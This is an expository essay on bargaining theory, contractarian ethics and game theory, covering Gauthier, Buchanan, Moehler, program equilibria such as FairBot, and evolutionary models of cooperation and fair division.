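*Morals From Rationality Alone?* (Messina and Wiens, 2020) shows that when two parties divide a fixed total *V* and value every unit alike, Nash's rule gives the first party ½(*V* + *d*₁ − *d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the parties' fallbacks. A party can therefore raise its share by improving its own fallback or by damaging the other's. Suppose both can fall back on 30, so they would split 100 evenly. The first then credibly threatens to burn the other's boat if the talks fail, which would lower the other's fallback by 30 and his own by 10, through effort and risk. The disagreement point moves from (30, 30) to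 (20, 0), and the split moves to 60–40. He gains 10 from the threat, even though carrying it out would leave him worse off.

Rawls's remark about threat advantage refers to this effect. He was criticising the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who in 1955 had applied game theory to two musicians in neighbouring flats, a pianist and a trumpeter, who can't both practise in peace. The trumpeter would rather both play at once than neither, while the pianist prefers silence. The trumpeter has less to lose if they fail to agree, so Braithwaite awards him more than half the evenings. Rawls thought that a principle that rewards threat advantage was not a conception of justice.

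The American economist James Buchanan lets bargaining start from what people hold by force. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he begins with a world without rights in which people produce goods, steal them and defend them. Each person puts effort into stealing and guarding until more effort would bring no net gain. This leads to a "natural distribution" that depends on strength and skill. Because fighting wastes resources, everyone can gain by agreeing to stop. The first social contract is an agreement to disarm that starts from this distribution.

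Buchanan writes that if some people are much stronger than others, the agreement may be "something similar to the slave contract". The weak agree to work for the strong, and in return they keep a little more than they could in the war of all against all.

An invented example shows how this could count as a bargain. Suppose two men could each make 20 alone if left in peace, or a total of 60 by working together. The stronger one instead forces the weaker to work for him. After paying for guards, he is left with 25, and the weaker man keeps 5. If they could make 60 by cooperating without the guards, the surplus over this arrangement would be 30, and under either bargaining rule the strong man would end up with 40 and the weak man with 20. This is a Pareto improvement and quadruples the weak man's income, but only to what he could have made alone in peace. If they had bargained from peace instead,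 each would have received 30.

Buchanan meant to explain how rights could arise where there were none, not to recommend slavery. But his explanation applies contractarians' shared assumptions more directly. If people take no interest in one another and no moral rules exist yet, they have no obvious reason to ignore what some have already gained by force.

### The Lockean proviso

Gauthier blocks the slave contract with the Lockean proviso, which he adapts from John Locke's account of how people can acquire property in a state of nature. Under the proviso, you may make someone else worse off only to avoid making yourself worse off. Gauthier counts you as having made someone worse off if they fare worse than they would have in your absence. People then bargain from what they would have if everyone had respected this rule.

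The effect can be large. Suppose the first party in the example that ended at 70–30 had seized his 40 from the second. The second would still have that 40 if the first were absent, so the proper disagreement point is (0, 40), and the split becomes 30–70. In Buchanan's world, the weak man would bargain from 20 instead of 5.

The proviso offers less protection to people who are merely poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the fine line between using violence to make someone give up their rights and using the prospect of poverty to get them to accept bad terms. Grasp did nothing to make McGee poor, so the proviso lets him use McGee's need for $100 to get half of the gold.

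Since Gauthier can't just declare that coercion is wrong, he has to show that selfish people would accept the proviso. In his story, masters who are tired of the effort of keeping slaves in line offer to put away the whips if the slaves promise to keep serving them voluntarily. Everyone seems to gain. But once the whips are gone, the former slaves have no reason to continue, because only the whips had made the terms attractive. Gauthier concludes that rational people don't keep agreements that merely preserve the results of coercion, so anyone who wants a lasting agreement has to start from a position free of coercion.

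This works only if the masters can't take up their whips again. If they can, the weak man in the earlier example will still compare his 20 with the 5 he would return to and keep working, so the agreement will be stable for as long as the difference in strength lasts. Gauthier has therefore given the strong a reason to respect the proviso only when they expect to lose their advantage or give it up, though the proviso most needs to restrain those who expect to keep it.

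Critics such as Peter Vanderschraaf and Carlsmith charge that the proviso already contains some of the morality Gauthier was supposed to derive from the bargain. Carlsmith calls it a kind of "proto-morality" that people have to accept before they can agree on morality proper. He also finds Gauthier's reasons for excluding threats uneven. One is that a rational person wouldn't carry out a threat that hurts himself, so nobody should believe it. But Gauthier has already argued that rational people can acquire a disposition to do things that don't benefit them at the time, and a disposition to carry out threats would be similarly useful. Carlsmith prefers Gauthier's other reason, that threats leave everyone worse off and rational people might therefore commit themselves in advance not to make them. He thinks Gauthier still needs to explain when, and from what position, they would make that commitment.

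Carlsmith tests the proviso with a case in which two men, Big and Little, are stranded on a small island and find enough fruit for 10 units of utility. Big is stronger and takes all of it. He then beats Little until Little grows him a garden worth another 5. Eventually Big offers to stop if Little will work willingly. Gauthier would have Little refuse and hold out for terms that take as their starting point a situation in which Big never beat him. Little may well do better if he can commit to refusing, but Big can also commit to refusing anything except his own offer, and the theory of rational choice gives no reason to favour Little's commitment over Big's.

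The comparison with the other person's absence also has strange results. Suppose the island would have grown 20 units of fruit with Big alone on it, because a second inhabitant damages the soil. With 15 units, Big is still worse off than he would have been without Little. He could then say that the beatings only make up for his loss, so it is unclear whether they violate the proviso.

Others have tried to reach fair terms without banning bargainers from using their strength. Binmore begins one of his papers on the social contract with Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is. He then tries to defend a version of Rawls's egalitarian conclusion for people constrained only by rational self-interest, keeping the orthodox theory of bargaining that Gauthier modified.

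### Whether equally rational people must get equal shares

Even with the disagreement point settled, Nash and Gauthier both rely on symmetry, the assumption that two parties in identical positions receive the same. Their results depend heavily on this assumption. Without it, Nash's other axioms also allow a rule that always gives one named party 60% of the surplus, or 99%.

*Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* recounts how Harsanyi and the economist Thomas Schelling disagreed about this assumption long before philosophers took it up. Harsanyi defended it by arguing that a rational bargainer can't expect an equally rational opponent to accept terms he would refuse in the opponent's place. Schelling replied that a bargain succeeds when each side expects the other to settle at the same point. Equality can create that expectation, but so can a custom, a precedent or a river on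 a map. If two brothers both know that the elder always gets two thirds, it is rational for the younger to ask for one third.

Thrasher (2013), in *Uniqueness and Symmetry in Bargaining Theories of Justice*, turns this into an objection to contractarianism. He argues that symmetry is a substantive constraint that doesn't follow from rationality, and that relying on it fatally undermines both Gauthier's theory and theories that use Nash's solution. Contractarians wanted to show that reason leads to a single set of terms. If they reach one only by assuming equal treatment, they have assumed part of what they wanted to show.

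Johanna Thoma replied in 2015 that contractarians can derive symmetry without moral assumptions if they are clear about their question. They ask what rational people would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise society, and such people could also decide how to bargain. Gauthier had stipulated that bargaining takes no time or resources, which removes time pressure, one of the main sources of unequal results. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two people take turns making offers and the surplus loses value while they wait. If the offers follow each other quickly and one person minds delay twice as much as the other, the more patient one gets two thirds of the surplus. If waiting did not reduce its value, patience would give neither an advantage.

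Thoma's reply seems a reasonable defence of symmetry for imaginary bargainers, but she does not claim to show that they would reach a unique agreement. She describes what the parties must believe once they have agreed, and leaves open how their beliefs come to match and whether they could match on more than one division. Her defence also gives little support to predictions about real agents, who have deadlines and run out of food at different times.

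Other proposals depart further from the standard theory. Vanderschraaf defends the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the same gain in utility and requires a way to compare one person's utility with another's. According to the abstract in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Strategic Justice and Conventions* (2021), Moehler objects that a formal requirement of this solution may limit Vanderschraaf's theory to societies where people already have an egalitarian sense of justice. Edward McClennen also favours the most egalitarian of the efficient outcomes. Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2015) explains that McClennen rejects the assumption that rational people maximize their own expected utility and replaces it with what he calls "full rationality". Like Gauthier's 2013 revision, this proposal is unlikely to persuade an egoist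 who accepts only ordinary maximization.

### Moehler's guaranteed minimum

Moehler is more cautious in *Minimal Morality* (2018). He leaves ordinary moral rules in place wherever people share enough moral ideals to live by them. He uses the contractarian argument only for conflicts in which the parties agree on no moral principle, can't accept a judge, and would otherwise fight. He assumes that people in these conflicts care about their own interests but would rather cooperate peacefully on nearly any terms than resort to violence.

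Moehler (2010), in *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, argues that Nash's solution alone can't keep the peace when people deal with one another repeatedly, because those left without enough to live on will take what they need by force. He therefore adds a guarantee of enough to live on, and later generalizes the result into the "weak principle of universalization". This principle requires each side in a conflict to let the other start from at least a minimum standard of living, if the disputed goods allow it. Beyond that, each gets what its bargaining power can secure.

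Moehler thus does without the proviso, and the strong may use their strength above the minimum. He claims that his principle is the only rational way to settle such conflicts. Messina and Wiens dispute this with a formal model of his argument. Moehler considers three options: one party takes everything, the other takes everything, or both follow his principle. Of these, his principle is the only peaceful arrangement that leaves both better off than fighting. But people could also adopt a fixed split, such as three eighths to one side and five eighths to the other. If fighting would leave each with 30 out of 100, any fixed split between 31–69 and 69–31 is stable once both expect it, because whoever insists on a different one starts a fight. Knowing who is stronger may help people settle on one of these splits, but it doesn't make the others irrational.

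Messina and Wiens also deny that self-interest favours the guaranteed minimum over Nash's plain solution. Suppose the strong party would get 40 by fighting, the weak party would get nothing, and a person needs 10 to live. Nash's split is 70–30, so the weak party already has enough to live on and has no reason to fight. On their reading of Moehler's principle, the guarantee moves the split to 60–40, and the strong party has no reason to hand over the extra 10.

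Now suppose the strong party would get 70 by fighting and the minimum is 20. Nash's split is 85–15, which leaves the weak party below the minimum. On the same reading, Moehler's principle gives the strong party only 65, so he would rather fight. Messina and Wiens prove that the strong party always does better by fighting than under Moehler's principle when Nash's split gives the weak party less than the minimum.

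Their proof depends on how they count the guarantee. They give the weak party 20 of the 100, then treat another 20 as his fallback when the two divide the remaining 80. If the guarantee only raises his fallback from 0 to 20 in a division of the full 100, the split is 75–25, which the strong party prefers to fighting. Moehler's idea still works in this simpler form if the weak party really would fight rather than accept 15. He would get nothing by fighting, so he must be desperate or at least appear desperate.

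This kind of guarantee most benefits people whose desperation is dangerous to others. *The Weak Principle of Universalization and the Vulnerable* (2019) examines how far Moehler's principle can protect animals and the weakest members of society, some of whom may have little bargaining power because of past injustice.

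## Theorems on repeated games and on agents that read each other's code

Binmore objected that Gauthier had changed the prisoner's dilemma by letting players see each other's dispositions. Game theorists often change the game deliberately, by letting the same players meet repeatedly or by letting each player's strategy read the other's before it acts. They then work out which outcomes self-interested players could sustain. They have proved that these outcomes include cooperation, but also many that heavily favour one side.

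### The folk theorem

Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and after each round there is a chance δ that they will play another. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, which is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

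5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

At that value the players expect only two rounds on average, so cooperation doesn't require a long game. The threat is also credible, because carrying it out doesn't require anyone to act against their own interest. Once the other player is going to defect forever, defecting is the best reply.

The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, generalizes this result. It says that almost any combination of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough, the game can produce those payoffs, and each player gets more than their *security level*. A player's security level is the payoff they can guarantee themselves whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player who always defects never gets less. As Conitzer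 and Oesterheld put it in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), the theorem only rules out leaving a player worse off than if everyone else "conspired to make her miserable".

Unequal divisions can be stable, just as equal ones can. Suppose Ann defects in every other round while Bob always cooperates, so she averages 4 per round and he averages 1.5. Suppose also that if either departs from this pattern, both defect forever after. Bob would then get only 1 per round, so he keeps cooperating if the chance of another round is at least about 0.85. If both are patient enough, Ann can defect in three rounds out of five, which gives her an average of 4.2 and Bob 1.2.

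The security level can also be very low. Suppose Ann can attack Bob, which leaves him with −4 whatever he does and gives her 1. Ann can then defect in every round while Bob cooperates for nothing, because if he ever stops, she will attack him in every later round. He would gain 1 in the round he refused but lose 4 in each later round, so he complies even if the chance of another round is only 0.2. This resembles Buchanan's slave contract. The arrangement meets every condition of the theorem, even though Bob does worse than if both defected.

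Repetition has other limits. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a nuclear war is fought only once. They also describe a model in which news of a defection spreads through a social network. As conditions gradually changed in the model, the group that could sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to no one. Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* gives an example in which two people sit on two committees. They can sustain cooperation if each chairs one committee, but not if the same person chairs both.

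### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed that players can cooperate even in a single round if each submits a computer program to play for them and the programs can read each other. His program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, so the player who deviated gets at most 1. This pair of programs is a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

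Gauthier's constrained maximizer could still change her mind after her partner had cooperated, but a player in Tennenholtz's game cannot, because the program that her partner read is the one that runs.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it defects if the other program's text has even one extra space. Two groups of programmers could have the same idea but write it slightly differently, and then programs from different groups would never cooperate with each other.

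### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduces a program called FairBot that can cooperate with programs unlike itself. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its rules of proof lead only to true conclusions, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

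It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet, since what each does depends on what it can prove about the other. In fact both cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Call the two programs F and G. The argument then goes as follows:

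1. Take the statement "F and G both cooperate", and suppose that a proof of it exists.
2. From that proof F can get a proof that G cooperates, so F cooperates. In the same way, G can get a proof that F cooperates, so G cooperates.
3. Therefore, if the statement is provable, it is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself, without the supposition in step 1.
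5. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

A real program can't search forever. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a version that considers only proofs up to a fixed length, and shows that it still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

The result depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that the other will defect end up defecting against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous. The proof is the argument above with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped throughout. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when one of these programs meets one that defects unless it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. The first program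 cooperates, and the second exploits it by defecting.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate no matter what. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, since FairBot could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting against them. Their PrudentBot therefore cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but exploits unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot has a precise version of the disposition to keep agreements only with those who would otherwise refuse to deal, which seemed to serve an egoist better than Gauthier's. Agents that can read each other perfectly may therefore still take advantage of anyone who can't or won't withhold cooperation.

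### Running the other program

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Instead of proving what another program will do, a program can run it and see, but if both programs start by running each other, neither finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, they start a chain of nested simulations, about a hundred deep on average, which ends when one of them cooperates by its 1% chance. Each program up the chain copies the one below, so both players cooperate. A player who submits a program that always defects gets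 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. His method also turns other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round. With three or more players, the simulations can multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep the simulations go.

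### How much agents need to know about each other

Gauthier's argument depended on how often honest people recognise each other (*p*) and how often cheats fool them (*q*). For FairBots with enough time to search, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so they benefit from constraint however rare constrained agents are. Most agents know much less about each other, and Gauthier's idea of translucency described their situation only loosely.

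Duclaux and colleagues make this idea exact with a model in which a program receives a probability for each program the other player might have submitted, instead of seeing the other program's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it is willing to cooperate with is high enough. They measure transparency from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the other program that this information removes.

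They calculated the equilibria for a set of eight programs, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. When programs had to be 80% sure before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative one appeared at 0.48. When programs had to be only 50% sure, the threshold was 0.14 if the information was about how programs behave and 0.07 if it was about how similar their code is. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency.

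These figures apply only to this small set of programs, and some figures depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. When Duclaux and colleagues assumed the opposite answer, cooperation was still possible at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

The information helps only if it reveals how the other program will act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, and neither picks a program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample cases is therefore not enough if it can recognise the tests and behave differently elsewhere. Gauthier's argument fails for the same reason when agents can change their dispositions in private.

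Agents may also learn to cooperate without proving anything. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026), Todorov, ten Napel and Müller study players who each control a number that affects how likely both of them are to cooperate. Each player keeps adjusting its number in the direction that raises its own payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both players starting at a 50% chance of cooperating, a small increase in a player's own chance of cooperating lowers its payoff by 1.5 times that increase, while the same increase in the other player's chance raises it by 3.5 times. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation at first if changing a player's number affects the other's behaviour more than 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, as strongly as its own. Players whose behaviour did not initially depend on each other's numbers, and who had to learn that dependence too, did not reliably end up cooperating.

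### Unfair terms

Readable code removes the need for repeated meetings, but it doesn't make the terms fairer. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for single-round games too. Any payoffs that the players could get by acting independently can result from a program equilibrium, provided nobody gets less than the others could hold them to. Each program does its part if the others have the agreed text, and punishes any player whose program differs. Ann's program could cooperate 40% of the time and Bob's always, which would again give them 4.2 and 1.2. Bob would comply, because any other program would get him at most 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however transparent the programs are.

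An example from Cooper and colleagues shows how much a party's share can depend on its power to punish. Two producers each choose between an action that gives 3 points to everyone and one that gives 8 points to themselves alone. A third player produces nothing but can take 3 points from one producer and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, all three get 6. This can be an equilibrium because the others can hold an uncooperative producer to 5. If the third player couldn't take points away, each producer could guarantee itself 8, so neither would settle for 6 and the third player would get nothing.

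Letting players transfer payoffs to each other helps them reach the largest total payoff, but not necessarily a fair division of it. In *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, Davoust and Rovatsos (2020) look for schemes of rewards and penalties that need no outside funding and that every self-interested player would accept. They show that if players can transfer payoffs and can predict how everyone would otherwise act, every game has such a scheme that achieves the largest total. But for any substantially different moral aim, such as equality, there are games in which no acceptable scheme achieves it. Suppose two players would get 40 and 10 by acting selfishly, and could get 70 in total by cooperating. Both could accept a split of 50 and 20, but the first would reject an equal split because 35 is less than 40.

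The players' cooperation can also harm people outside the game. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions sellers who promise to match any competitor's price. No seller can then win customers by charging less, so each does best to charge what a monopolist would, and the sellers gain at their customers' expense.

### Hidden code and the race to commit

In a prisoner's dilemma where only one player's code is readable, a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues implies that both players will defect in any equilibrium where neither chooses a program at random. The hidden player can always switch to defecting without the other noticing, so the readable player has no reason to cooperate. Hiding one's code is an advantage only against someone who cooperates anyway, whether by mistake or because they have no choice.

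Having readable code can hurt or help an agent in bargaining. The two fishermen, for example, catch 4 fish each alone and 14 together. If one of them uses a program that accepts anything above 4, the other can read it and offer him 5. But if the program refuses anything below 9, the other does best to give him 9 and keep 5, since he would get only 4 alone.

Each fisherman therefore has a reason to commit to such a program before the other does, which creates a commitment race. If both demand 9 without knowing about the other's demand, there aren't enough fish and each goes back to catching 4 alone. An agent that takes time to study the other side is also at a disadvantage, because it may find that the other has already committed and that its best choice is now to give in. It could decide in advance never to give in to such demands, but that is also a commitment, and two agents with incompatible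 commitments will both lose.

Committing in small steps can help players cooperate. Conitzer describes two players who take turns adding lines to their programs, where each line commits its owner to cooperate with a further 40% probability. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the first player adds a line and the second refuses to, the first will defect 60% of the time. The second then gets at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, less than the 2 that each gets from full cooperation.

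The order in which players give up options can matter. In another of Conitzer's examples, two players would get 0 and −4 if they acted separately, but can reach 4 and 1 by giving up options in turn. This works only if player 2 goes first and gives up an option that could leave player 1 with −10. If player 1 goes first, he gives up his protection against that option while player 2 can still use it.

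## Tournaments and evolutionary models

The folk theorem allows so many stable outcomes that nobody can use it to predict which one players would reach. Researchers study that question with simulations in which many strategies play against each other. In some simulations, the strategies that score well also become more common, because their users have more offspring or other people copy them.

### Axelrod's tournaments

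Around 1980 the American political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that cooperated at random half the time, and the highest average score won (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*). The first tournament had 14 entries, and Anatol Rapoport won it with tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

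Axelrod (1980) describes a second tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Its 62 entrants knew the results of the first. This time they did not know how long the matches would last, so nobody could plan to defect in the final round. Tit for tat won again.

Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won overall because it scored 3 points a round with cooperative programs, while programs that defected against it could exploit it for only one round before it defected in return. Axelrod gave five reasons for its success: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to beat its opponent, and it is simple enough for others to understand.

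Knight and colleagues restored the surviving code from the second tournament and ran it 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen won another 31%. It behaves much like tit for tat but tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and gives up on opponents that seem random or hostile. The field suited both programs, since the entries cooperated in 75% of their moves and many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit for tat.

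Tit for tat does worse when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns punishing each other until another accident changes the pattern. In a long enough match, they spend a quarter of the time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the accidents are, and average 2.25 points a round instead of 3. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being reversed, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat, and the winner cooperated less than the average program. They also ran a mistake-free tournament of 272 strategies, where most of the top places went to programs that researchers had trained by machine learning. These programs cooperated with one another but seemed to exploit weaker players.

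A strategy can also win a tournament and still be displaced in an evolving population. Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone uses it, any small group that tries something else does worse. Lorberbaum proved in 1994 that no strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma passes this test. Tit for tat fails because unconditional cooperators do just as well among tit-for-tat players as those players do themselves, so their numbers can grow by chance. In long matches, a defector gets about 5 a round from each unconditional cooperator and about 1 from each tit-for-tat player. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than half the population, the defector averages more than the 3 a round that players get from mutual cooperation, and defection spreads. A society of reciprocators can therefore decay because too many of its members have stopped checking whether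 others reciprocate. However, Robert Boyd had shown in 1989 that some strategies can be stable when players make mistakes, because the mistakes expose differences between strategies that otherwise behave identically.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player set how the two players' scores relate, whatever the other player does. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) explains one type, called extortion. An extortioner ensures that its average score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by a fixed multiple of the amount by which the other player's average score exceeds 1.

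To gain three times as much as the other player above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, an extortioner can cooperate with probability 11/13 after both cooperated, 1/2 after only the other player defected, 7/26 after only the extortioner defected, and 0 after both defected. Against someone who always cooperates, it averages 3.73 and the other player averages 1.91. The other player could punish it by always defecting, but would then get only 1. A player who adjusts their behaviour to earn more therefore ends up cooperating fully on these terms. The folk theorem already allowed divisions this unequal, but an extortioner can impose one without the other player ever expecting or accepting it.

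Extortion fails once it becomes popular, because two extortioners earn only 1 point each when they meet. Hilbe and colleagues found that it did well only in very small populations, where outscoring one's neighbour matters more than earning a high score. In larger populations, it helped cooperation evolve. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then displace them.

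The result changes if the two players come from separate populations, such as rulers and subjects, because extortioners then never have to meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they adapted to whatever the hosts did, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the surplus. Biologists call it a Red King effect when the side that changes more slowly gets the larger share. A group that doesn't need to adapt thus has a kind of bargaining power that isn't reflected in the payoffs.

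Within a single population, generosity does much better. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, study strategies that cooperate fully with cooperators and punish defection only mildly, so that the generous player bears the larger part of any loss when cooperation breaks down. In their simulations, populations that could adopt any strategy based on the last round spent over 100 times longer near the most robust of these strategies than expected by chance. However, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) shows that strategies of Press and Dyson's kind can be stable, and exploit everyone else, if their users can recognise each other.

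People do not always adapt to an extortioner as the theory predicts. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched volunteers with extortionate or generous opponents. The extortioners outscored every human they played but earned less than the generous opponents, because people refused to cooperate fully even though this cost them money. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite result for longer games in which people knew they were playing a computer. They may have seen no point in punishing one. In either case, the victim's power to withhold cooperation limited extortion.

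### Danielson's players

The philosopher Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's theory directly in *Artificial Morality* (1992) by writing programs that compete in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program can examine how the other would respond before it acts. His conditional cooperator, modelled on the constrained maximizer, cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. His reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other player would defect if it did not cooperate, much as PrudentBot does.

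With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a population with equal numbers of four types would score as follows (each row gives that player's points against each opponent):

| | Unconditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator | Reciprocal cooperator | Defector | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
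| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Danielson concluded that the reciprocal cooperator improves on Gauthier's agent. Its whole advantage comes from exploiting unconditional cooperators, and without them the two types would tie. This exploitation may even help to keep the population cooperative, since defectors also depend on unconditional cooperators and do badly when there are few of them. But it is hard to accept as a model of morality, because the players treated worst are those who never harm anybody.

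### Dividing a cake

The American philosopher Brian Skyrms turned from whether people cooperate to how they divide what they gain. In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, he imagines two people with equal claims to a chocolate cake. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than one cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly one cake is a Nash equilibrium, including 90% and 10%, so rationality alone does not explain why people in experiments ask for half.

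Skyrms looks for the explanation in a process called the *replicator dynamics*. The share of the population that uses a strategy grows or shrinks each generation in proportion to how well the strategy does compared with the average:

new share = old share × (strategy's average payoff / population's average payoff)

Suppose people can demand 1/3 (modest), 1/2 (fair) or 2/3 (greedy). Modest people always get their third. Fair people get their half unless they meet someone greedy, and greedy people get their two thirds only when they meet someone modest.

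If everyone is fair, nobody can gain by changing. But a population that is half greedy and half modest is also stable. Greedy people get 2/3 in half of their meetings, so they average 1/3, the same as the modest. A fair newcomer would get 1/2 in half of her meetings and average only 1/4. If the greedy became more common, they would meet each other more often and do worse than the modest, so their numbers would fall again. This population wastes a third of the cake, so its members average 1/3 instead of the 1/2 they would get if everyone were fair.

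A population's starting mix determines which of these states it reaches. Suppose 10% are fair and the rest are split evenly between modest and greedy. After one generation, the fair have fallen to 8.8%, and they eventually disappear. If the fair start at 20%, they hold steady for a generation while the greedy decline from 40% to 36%. A generation later, the greedy are below a third of the population, so demanding half becomes better than demanding a third, and the fair eventually take over.

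Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, report what happens when two people divide ten dimes and can demand any number of them. Out of 100,000 random starting points, the replicator dynamics led to these results:

| Where the population ended up | Starting points |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4 and others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3 and others 7 | 8,801 |
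| More unequal mixtures | 1,521 |

Random experiments can eventually push a population out of an unequal mixture. The economist Peyton Young proved that if experiments are rare enough, a population spends nearly all its time at equal division in the very long run. But Alexander and Skyrms point out that for 10,000 people to escape a mixture of demands for 4 and 6, 1,334 of those demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same moment.

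### Who meets whom

Fair people gain most from meeting their own kind, so Skyrms also considers populations in which people meet others like themselves more often than they would by chance. If a share *p* of the population uses a strategy, he raises the chance that its users meet one another from *p* to *p* + *e*(1 − *p*). When *e* is 0.2, nearly every starting point that includes all three types leads to equal division.

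D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, question whether every type would meet its own kind more often. If people choose their partners, the fair have a reason to seek each other out, but the modest get a third whoever they meet, and the greedy do best to avoid each other. When D'Arms and colleagues gave only the fair a correlation of 0.2, the mixture of greedy and modest became stable again. A fair newcomer to that mixture gets about 0.1 from meeting her own kind and 0.2 from meeting the modest. Her total of 0.3 is less than the 1/3 that the modest get.

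Once the greedy could avoid each other to the same degree, the set of starting points that led to the unequal mixture grew by about 67%. It grew by roughly another 13% when being choosy about partners carried a penalty, since the modest never incur it. As in Gauthier's argument, the ability to read other people also helps those who exploit them.

Alexander and Skyrms found that fixed neighbourhoods can also create correlation that favours equal division, without anyone choosing it. In their simulation, 10,000 players on a grid each divided ten dimes with each of eight neighbours, then copied the most successful person nearby. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. When players instead had eight random partners every generation, it took over in only about 68% of trials.

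Fairness spreads on the grid because fair players at the edge of a fair neighbourhood earn more than the greedy players facing them. On a straight edge, a fair player has five fair neighbours, who each leave her 5 dimes. If two of her three neighbours across the edge demand only 4, she gets 5 from each of them too, for a total of 35. A greedy player facing her gets nothing from his three fair neighbours and at most 30 from the other five. The people around him therefore have a more successful player to copy. This is good evidence that fair division can spread among people who live in one place and imitate their neighbours. It is much less relevant to people who search widely for partners, as D'Arms and colleagues rightly say clever agents would.

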